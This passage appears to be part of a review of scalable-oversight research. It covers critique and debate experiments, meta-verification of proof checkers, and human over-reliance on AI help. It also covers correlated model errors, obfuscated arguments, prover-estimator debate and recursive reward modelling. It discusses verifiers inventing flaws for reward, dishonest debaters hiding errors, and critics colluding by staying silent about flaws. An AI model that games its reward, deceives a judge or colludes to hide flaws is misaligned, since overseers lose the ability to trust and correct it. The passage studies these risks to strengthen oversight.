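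Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it leaves out a necessary case. A verifier that overlooks the missing case but reports a nonexistent algebra mistake could give it 0 and earn the full reward. A supervisor would correctly learn that the proof is unsound, but would be misled about why if they relied on the explanation.

Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They changed the verifier's reward to the accuracy of its score multiplied by the quality of its analysis, so a correct score based on an invented problem could receive no reward.

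The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so human ratings would be stronger evidence. The meta-verifier is also better at catching invented problems than omitted ones. If one real flaw is enough to justify a score of 0, the analysis could leave out others and still get a high rating.

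*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) uses revisions to detect faulty reasoning in critiques. A model revises the same answer several times using a critique, and the critic gets a higher reward if the revisions tend to be correct. A critique that reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning should help less. This training improved both the model's critiques and its own answers, but it tests the reasoning only indirectly, because a model may correct an answer despite a bad explanation.

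Trainers can also compare a model's critique with one a person wrote. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does this, but notes that good human critiques are difficult and expensive to collect. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) aims to get more use out of each one by turning human critiques into general criteria. A model called MetaCritic then applies these criteria to examples where people recorded only which answer they preferred. The method improved results on seven benchmarks. It could help a critic recognise a familiar kind of flaw in new material, but the criteria still come from what people noticed.

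Shao and colleagues eventually stopped using human labels for new proofs. As their proof-writing model improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. The researchers therefore had the verifier analyse each proof many times and used repeated meta-verification to check any problems it reported. If enough analyses gave the lowest score for reasons the checks confirmed, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a valid problem, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

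This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The process relies on the same idea as the argument about unknown vulnerabilities, that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one. Repeated analysis can also catch errors that a single attempt would miss. But if the verifier never notices a certain kind of error, the process will label proofs containing it as sound, and the next verifier will learn from those labels.

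## When does a critique improve the supervisor's verdict?

A supervisor may approve an answer even after a critic describes a real flaw in it, because they misunderstand the critique, doubt it or never check it. They may also believe a false critique and reject a good answer. Training uses the supervisor's verdict, so a better critic makes no difference unless the verdicts improve too.

To test whether a critique helps, researchers collect verdicts on the same answers with and without one. Many use a weaker AI model as the supervisor, which they call the judge, because it can give thousands of verdicts cheaply. Others use people, who may make different mistakes.

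### Debate with and without hidden evidence

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer and no second model can object. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate gave better verdicts than consultancy on questions about a passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate's gains over consultancy were small or absent on those problems.

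When the judge can't see the passage, a debater can help just by quoting the right sentence from it. Most supervisors of code or proofs need a different kind of help, which is finding errors in work they can already read.

Some earlier experiments also told the models which answer to defend, so a consultant sometimes had to argue for an answer it would not have given. This could make consultancy look worse than it is.

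### Five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything and let each model take its own position. They tested five pairs of models. In each pair, a stronger model solved problems and a weaker one judged the solutions.

1. The stronger model, acting as proposer, solves a problem.
2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it.
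3. Proposer and critic each write two rounds of arguments. Within a round, neither sees what the other is writing.
4. The judge decides whether the solution is correct.

The consultancy setup had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks, where a correct program had to pass hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

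Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 75% of the time without catching a single error. Macro-F1 gives each of the two possible verdicts its own score and averages them:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

This judge has 75 hits, 25 false alarms and no misses for the verdict "correct", so its F1 for that verdict is 150/175, or 0.86. It has no hits for "incorrect", so its F1 there is 0. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.43.

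| Stronger model / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
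| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so they put the overall range at 7 to 16 points. The last two results don't prove that debate had no effect, because the experiment couldn't reliably detect gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. False positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while false negatives hardly changed. For the larger Qwen pair, false positives fell from 16.0% to 8.7%. About 26% of that model's solutions were wrong, so the judge went from approving roughly 60% of the wrong solutions to a third. Training on the improved verdicts would still reward many errors.

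Consultancy, by contrast, made the puzzle judges more willing to approve, whether or not the solution was right. Reading the proposer's arguments raised Opus 4.5's rate of wrong approvals from 16.0% to 27.7% and lowered its rate of wrong rejections from 21.0% to 2.5%, compared with seeing only the solution.

The rounds of argument after the critic's first reply made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, one critique cost about 2 cents per programming task, compared with 6 cents for a full debate. Nobody trained a model on these verdicts, so the later arguments could still be useful in training.

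### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

The first condition requires more than checking being easier than solving. Every stronger model in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairs where debate failed. But in those pairs the judge could already classify solutions about as well as the critic. The critic was 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pair and slightly worse in the gpt-oss pair.

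One programming problem illustrates the second condition. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found no error and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through a new three-node case, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5 when the requested total was smaller, and rejected the program.

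In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1, though the critic wrongly reported that it printed 0. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the code had no such rule. The judge approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. They counted only cases where the verdict was right.

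| Judge | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The three judges that benefited | 78–100% | 91–100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The two weaker judges seem to have relied on the critic instead of doing their own checking. No person verified Claude's classifications, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large to be explained by a few misread transcripts.

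The evidence is stronger for the first condition than for the second. Both conditions failed in both unsuccessful pairs, so the results can't separate their effects. A critic that is no better than the judge has little to offer, even if the judge checks every claim. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, but a judge that copied the critic without checking would match it too. A better test of the second condition would pair a good critic with a judge that doesn't check.

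Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so the explanation may partly restate that fact. They recommend measuring a critic's advantage on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on it. This is practical, but it assumes the critic will do as well on problems without known answers.

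### How the judge's own ability changes the result

Elasky and colleagues kept the solutions and arguments the same but reran the judging step for the larger Qwen pair with a stronger judge, with simpler instructions, and with both.

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1 with consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
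| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate did about equally well every time, and the gain shrank because the judge got better without a critic. Half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that held the judge back, so a large gain can mean that the critic is good or that the judge was doing badly on its own.

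Those instructions were meant to make the judge more careful by having it distrust the proposer's defence of its own work and verify the work independently. In some cases, the judge invented errors instead. It rejected one correct program, which both proposer and critic had approved, for writing to position −1 of a list, even though the line just before had ruled that out. Simpler instructions didn't help every judge, though. They made gpt-oss-20B worse, partly because it more often gave its verdict in a form the researchers' software couldn't read.

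Measuring the gain from a critique also requires a reliable answer key. In earlier trials on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false positive rate from 30%, when the judge saw only the answer, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks and tests. One task specified a series of dates that included both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test required nine. When the judge approved a program that returned ten, the benchmark counted that as a false positive. An automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks.

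### When people rely on help too much

Whether assistance helps on balance depends on how often the assistant is right and how people respond when it is wrong. Suppose the assistant is right in a share c of cases. Its help raises people's accuracy by g in those cases and lowers it by l in the rest. The overall change is

c × g − (1 − c) × l

Jain and colleagues measured both effects in their fact-checking experiment, on the sentences that the AI fact-checker was unsure about.

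| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |
| Two full explanations, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people both the AI's reasoning and its verdict helped most when the AI was right, raising their accuracy by almost 15 points. The AI fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences (c = 60.5%), so a fall of about 22 points when it was wrong would cancel out that gain. Overall, people who saw both were not significantly more accurate than people without help.

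Search results and quotations were the only form of help that improved verdicts when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong. One possible reason is that the AI can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence, while a person who sees only the evidence can still draw the right one. This is another reason for a critic to include a failing test along with its conclusion and argument.

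The two opposing explanations were a simple form of debate. They prevented over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored them because they were twice as long as the next-longest form of help. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides. For both reasons, this is a weak test of how much a good critic could help people.

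### Why a team may do no better than the AI alone

Helping people do better than they would alone is easier than helping them do better than the AI. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review of earlier experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that it is harder for people to add anything when the AI is more accurate than they are. Teams can also do worse than either member alone.

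In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. A single person without help was right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people on 80.6%. When people checked every sentence, the fact-checker's help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the fact-checker alone. The fact-checker was confident about most sentences and nearly always right when it was confident, so people had little to correct and many chances to introduce errors.

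The team beat the fact-checker only when people judged just the sentences it was unsure about, roughly 15% of the total. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. People judged the sentences where that share was 62% or less. With search results and quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of these sentences, 24 points more than the fact-checker. This raised accuracy across all sentences from 87.7% to 91.3%.

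Part of this improvement may have come from practice. The unassisted round came first, and the researchers let people who had already taken part join the assisted round. In a later round, more experienced people without help raised the combined accuracy to 90.3%, from 89.3% in the first. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so it might work less well on new ones.

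Dividing the work by confidence also requires the AI to be unsure in the cases where it is likely to be wrong. If a supervised model confidently makes an error and the fact-checker confidently misses it, no person will see the sentence that contains it. This method is therefore better suited to finding ordinary mistakes than hidden information.

### What the supervisor looks at

A critique can change the verdict by changing what the supervisor checks. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues had reviewed, the judge's false positives on puzzles nearly always involved accepting the proposer's rule and testing only whether the solution followed it.

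In one puzzle, the proposer claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, two of them mirrored. The judge approved a grid with 165 wrong cells after confirming rows that the proposer had already checked. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the rule, but the judge didn't test that example. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected to the repeated copies and then dropped the point. The judge still followed up the objection, checked it against all five examples and rejected the solution.

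The same influence can narrow a supervisor's attention, as it seems to have done in the code-review trial by Tufano and colleagues. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that an early judgement in scientific peer review can anchor later ones, but they cite other research for this and don't measure it themselves. They propose that whoever writes a critique should not also decide how much it counts. A second reviewer would check whether the criticism interprets the paper correctly, whether the evidence supports it and whether the problem is serious enough to affect the decision.

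Wang and colleagues tried one version of this on a single paper. An AI system wrote a critique, and four people recorded where they agreed or disagreed with it and what it had left out. All four found this easier than writing an ordinary review, and two chose to consult the original paper. A supervisor who reads only the critique can judge whether its arguments make sense, but has little chance of noticing an omission. The trial was too small to show how often people would skip the original.

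### How capable does the critic have to be?

OpenAI's proposal called for assistants as capable as the supervised model. Elasky and colleagues met this requirement by using the same model to solve each problem and criticise the solution. They report that the critics still agreed with between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions, depending on the pair. Opus 4.6 accepted about half of its own wrong solutions.

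How much critiques improve the verdict depends on how many of the supervised model's errors the critic recognises and the supervisor would miss. A critic weaker than the supervised model could still help a much weaker supervisor.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how an overseer's success rate changes as the gap between it and the overseen model grows. The study used four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game. It measured ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. At the same rating gap, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but in every game success became less likely as the overseen model grew stronger.

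One response is to oversee models in stages, so that a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier but add points where the chain can fail. For example, if each of five checks independently succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a critic doesn't need to solve a problem to suggest a useful correction, such as checking a boundary case or a missing condition. In their experiments, a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer and the strong model revised it.

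| Test | Strong model and critic | First answers correct | Revised answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | Phi-4, 14B and 3.8B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | Phi-4, 14B and 3.8B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Qwen3, 8B and 1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The mathematics test had 60 problems, so that gain amounts to two more correct answers. It's also unclear how much the critiques contributed, because the researchers didn't test whether the strong model would improve by revising its answer without a critique. On IFEval, when they deliberately reused critiques that had turned correct answers into wrong ones, 68.3% of the revised answers were still correct, compared with 61.6% of first answers. Simply making a second attempt may therefore explain much of the improvement.

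Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a good critique, but without seeing one. They kept a critique for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The model's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Its score on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round of training.

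To apply this filter, the researchers had to know which answers were correct. The method as tested therefore doesn't work for tasks where neither the critic nor anyone else can judge the answers. Jin and colleagues also measured the strong model's answers, not anyone's verdict on them. A supervisor who receives a revised answer still has to decide whether to approve it.

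## What would stop an assistance model from concealing the same problems?

The easiest way to get an assistant as capable as the supervised model is to build it in much the same way, or to use the same model for both jobs, as Saunders and colleagues did. But an assistant with the same design and training data may also fail in the same ways. It may overlook a flaw because it makes the same mistake, or notice the flaw and not report it because it has picked up the same aims.

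Changing the rewards can give an assistant an incentive to report flaws it has detected. This does little about flaws that both the assistant and the supervised model miss, which can only be addressed with an assistant that makes different mistakes from the model it checks.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often language models go wrong together. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

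κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options, averaged over all questions. To calculate chance agreement, let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let m be the number of options per question. If the models spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, then

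chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

For example, if both models assign the correct option an average probability of 80% and each question has four options, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.80 then gives a κ of about 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

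The same measure shows how much a second critic helps. Suppose two critics each miss 20% of flaws, and κ measures their agreement on whether each flaw is found or missed. The share of flaws that both miss is then 4% + 16% × κ.

| κ between the critics | Flaws that both miss | Flaws per 100 that only the second critic finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

The second critic is equally accurate in all three cases. A weaker critic could be more useful than one as capable as the first. If the second critic missed 30% of flaws, independently of the first, only 6% would be missed by both, half as many as with two more accurate critics whose κ is 0.5.

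Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since good models earn higher scores and also resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge.

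For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model had answered more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly, 51% against 41%. Judges also favored similar models from other families, so using a judge from a different developer doesn't necessarily avoid the bias.

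Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions didn't seem to account for this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, a second model will become less useful as a check as models improve, which is when supervisors will depend on it most.

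This evidence may not apply to reviewing long programs, because the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions and a critic reading a long program may notice things that the same model missed while writing it. The study also shows only correlations. To show that similarity itself biases a judge, researchers would have to make the judge and the model it judges less similar without making either less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

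Another result supports choosing an assistant that differs from the model it helps supervise. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different errors. Some of the improvement was on questions that the stronger model got wrong even when trained on correct labels instead, so the weaker model must have contributed knowledge of its own.

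### Making disclosure pay

An assistant that notices a flaw needs an incentive to report it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a zero-sum game between two models, in which one model's gain is the other's loss. Each model states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks a winner. A model that keeps quiet about its opponent's mistake therefore gives up a chance to win.

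In a simplified version with invented numbers, an author gives an answer, and a critic either objects or says nothing. The winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. The judge upholds 80% of true objections and 20% of false ones.

| Author's answer | Critic says nothing | Critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Author +1, critic −1 | Author +0.6, critic −0.6 |
| Flawed | Author +1, critic −1 | Author −0.6, critic +0.6 |

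The critic never gains by hiding a flaw under this scoring. Even if the judge upheld only 10% of true objections, the critic would average −0.8 points for raising one, compared with −1 for saying nothing. Under the earlier scheme, silence carried no penalty and a rejected critique lost 3 points, so the critic needed a 75% chance of being upheld to break even by objecting.

The drawback is that the critic also objects to sound answers. The incentive to be honest is the author's, since it can expect an objection either way and does better with a sound answer. In general, if the judge upholds true objections with probability q and false ones with probability f, the author's expected reward is 1 − 2f for a sound answer and 1 − 2q for a flawed one. The author therefore does better by being honest only if q is greater than f.

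The proposal depends on a similar condition, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question. Leike and colleagues asked whether the condition holds for statements that people can't easily check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception. The debate experiments in the previous section can't settle either question because they used problems with known answers.

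Honesty also depends on several other conditions:

- The debaters must be about equally strong, since a stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggested having one model play both sides.
- Training must settle close to the best strategies. It could instead go in circles, with both debaters becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then losing to a debater that starts lying again.
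- The judge must be willing to give up a mistaken belief. People tend to accept arguments for what they already think, and a debater could exploit this.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues mentioned the zero-sum game without formally analysing it. They did prove what perfect play could achieve, but only hoped that real training would come close to it.

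Their proof shows how a short debate can settle a question too large for the judge. Suppose a debater claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The opponent asks for separate counts, and the debater gives 95 up to 500 and 74 from 501 to 1,000. The first count is correct, so the opponent challenges the second, and the debater has to split that range too. After about ten splits, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

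With perfect debaters and a polynomial number of rounds, this method can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. But the method requires the opponent to know which half contains the error.

### Errors that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried debate on physics questions, with people in all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this an obfuscated argument.

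Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too much computation. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

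Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably explain the quick test to the judge. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. Each was a tree of reasonable-sounding claims, and nothing at the early branches indicated which side contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. They gave examples but didn't measure how often a skilled opponent would find the error.

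Suppose an honest and a dishonest argument each have 1,000 steps, and the dishonest one has a single false step. A judge who checks 20 steps of the dishonest argument at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, the judge can't tell the two arguments apart. Checking all 1,000 steps would reveal the false one, but then the debate would save no work.

An honest critic of an obfuscated argument can only say that there must be an error somewhere, which is also what a dishonest critic would say about a sound argument. If the judge ignores such vague objections, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge accepts them, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, even a sound one. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a critic that fails to name a flaw is hiding something.

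Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions can't rest on arguments of either kind. For instance, an expert may be right because of long experience but unable to explain each step to someone without it.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect to do better using only an efficient strategy. This avoids obfuscation, but the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument. A large program's author would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

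### Letting the second model be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which one model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. A second model, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the error in a false claim.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The prover gets a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its own answer.
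2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1). It then splits the question into subclaims that together decide the answer.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these makes each subclaim true or false, which gives a result of 1 or 0 for the original question.
4. The prover receives a weight × its +1, 0 or −1 from step 2 × (the result − the estimator's earlier probability). The estimator loses the same amount.
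5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim. Later rounds carry more weight, and in the last round a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

This penalises an estimator for giving inconsistent probabilities. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 60%, then gives the subclaims probabilities that imply 90% for the claim. If the prover had marked 60% as too low, the prover gains 0.3 on average, before weighting.

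Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. In an ordinary debate, the critic would have to pick the false one and would be right one time in ten. Here the estimator can report that one of the ten is false and assign each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and challenges 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero because it can't locate the error either.

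The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. Let d be the number of levels of subclaims, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument has sensitivity ρ, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. The result allows for a small share of questions on which these conditions fail.
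- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation.

With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest prover that meets the conditions can earn at least 0.0625. A prover that is right on 60% of questions can earn at most 0.0375 + η, so the honest prover earns more if η is below 0.025. With ρ = 4, that limit falls to about 0.0016, and the estimator needs far more computation to keep η below it.

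The sensitivity condition, called ρ-stability, means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies find that a drug works, and 80 of 120 studies do. At least 20 of the 80 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 or more are wrong is at most 4%, even if errors tend to occur together, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof almost certain to fail.

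An honest prover may lose if all its arguments are as delicate as that proof, because the estimator can defeat them by lowering many probabilities slightly. The second result doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing a delicate argument. The protocol therefore tends to err by rejecting good work. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proofs that a computer can check.

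The paper's original definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the error and added the three researchers who had found and fixed it as authors.

The theorem is still far from a working assistant. It shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure in the proof can't be run in practice because it needs the correct answers at every step. The computation the procedure requires also grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. And the guarantee covers only average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.

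A real estimator may also share the prover's mistakes. If both models are confident of a false subclaim, the estimator may give it a 99% chance of being true, and the prover has no reason to single it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves name two other open problems: systematic errors in human judgement and the possibility that debaters hide information in the subclaims.

### Assistants that check other assistants

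If one assistant's report is too hard to judge, a second assistant can help the supervisor judge it, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example with a large change to a program:

1. One model writes the code, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The critic disputes one of these steps, which uses a function from an outside library.
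4. The author quotes the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library.

A person can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the code.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike favours, applies the same idea to training. People judge each assistance task separately, then use the trained assistants to judge larger tasks. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he says that people should be able to trace every evaluation back to human judgements. He warns against trusting models to carry good behaviour over to tasks that nobody evaluates.

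The whole structure therefore depends on the smallest tasks, which people must judge correctly without help, and this can be hard. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the final claims to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Each honest argument already contained about 30 claims when they had expanded less than half of it. If a judge has to assess 60 claims and has an independent 99% chance of being right about each, the chance of being right about all of them is only 55%.

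Correct answers to the small tasks must also produce a correct answer to the large one. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that were misleading as a whole, so an opponent who had to challenge a single claim had no false one to pick. They therefore let debaters also dispute whether the claims supported the answer. They also proposed saving a copy of the model at each statement, so that debaters couldn't later change what they had meant by it. The opponent could question this copy, which would have no record of the later debate.

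Neither change solves the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano expect to affect iterated amplification too. There, a model could break a question into subquestions that include some it can't answer. People may be unable to tell such a set from a good one without going through every branch.

Leike replies that recursive reward modelling relies more heavily on evaluation being easier than generation, and he accepts that it won't work well where evaluation isn't easier. But he thinks it only needs to work long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, which is research into making AI systems do what people intend.

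### If the models cooperate

Opposed rewards seem to depend on each model trying to win. But the supervised model and its critic could share an unwanted aim, which the supervisor would train out of both models after discovering it. The critic might then stay silent to protect the aim, even though it would lose points by doing so.

One reply is that training makes losing strategies less common, so a critic that regularly loses by staying silent should become more likely to object, whatever its initial aims. This works only if the critic objects at least occasionally during training and the judge upholds some of those objections. The argument is therefore weakest for flaws that the supervisor can't confirm.

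The rewards also have to stay opposed. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but rejected this because the debaters could then support each other's lies. In the payoff example above, if the author and the critic each earned a point whenever the judge approved the answer, the critic would do best by never objecting. With opposed rewards, they can't both gain, and Irving and colleagues argue that this remains true over many debates, so a model gains nothing by doing its opponent a favour in the hope of getting one back.

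Separate rewards give weaker protection than opposed rewards. A critic's reward can depend only on its own critiques, not on the supervised model's success. This removes a reason to help the supervised model, but unlike opposed rewards, it doesn't penalise the critic for staying silent about a flaw unless the flaw was planted.

Another reply is to train the two models separately, on different data or at different companies, so they are less likely to acquire the same aim. But *AI safety via debate* suggests having one model play both sides to keep them equally strong. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each side see the other's earlier internal activations, which they thought would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. This access would help only if the side that discovered a lie exposed it.

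The choice is between an assistant with the same knowledge as the supervised model and one that is less likely to share its aims. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that separately developed models may still make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. But the study measured errors, and models that make the same errors don't necessarily have the same aims. It did not estimate how likely separately trained models are to share an aim, or to cooperate if they do.

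### The dispute over Leike's plan

Leike argued in 2022 that the evidence on hidden knowledge was more encouraging than many researchers had expected. He called the discriminator-critique gap that Saunders and colleagues measured "surprisingly small". His team then struggled to find a clear example of one in simple tasks, or even in a set of programs made for the purpose. He asked why the problem was so hard to demonstrate if it was serious, though it worried him that the gap didn't shrink in larger models.

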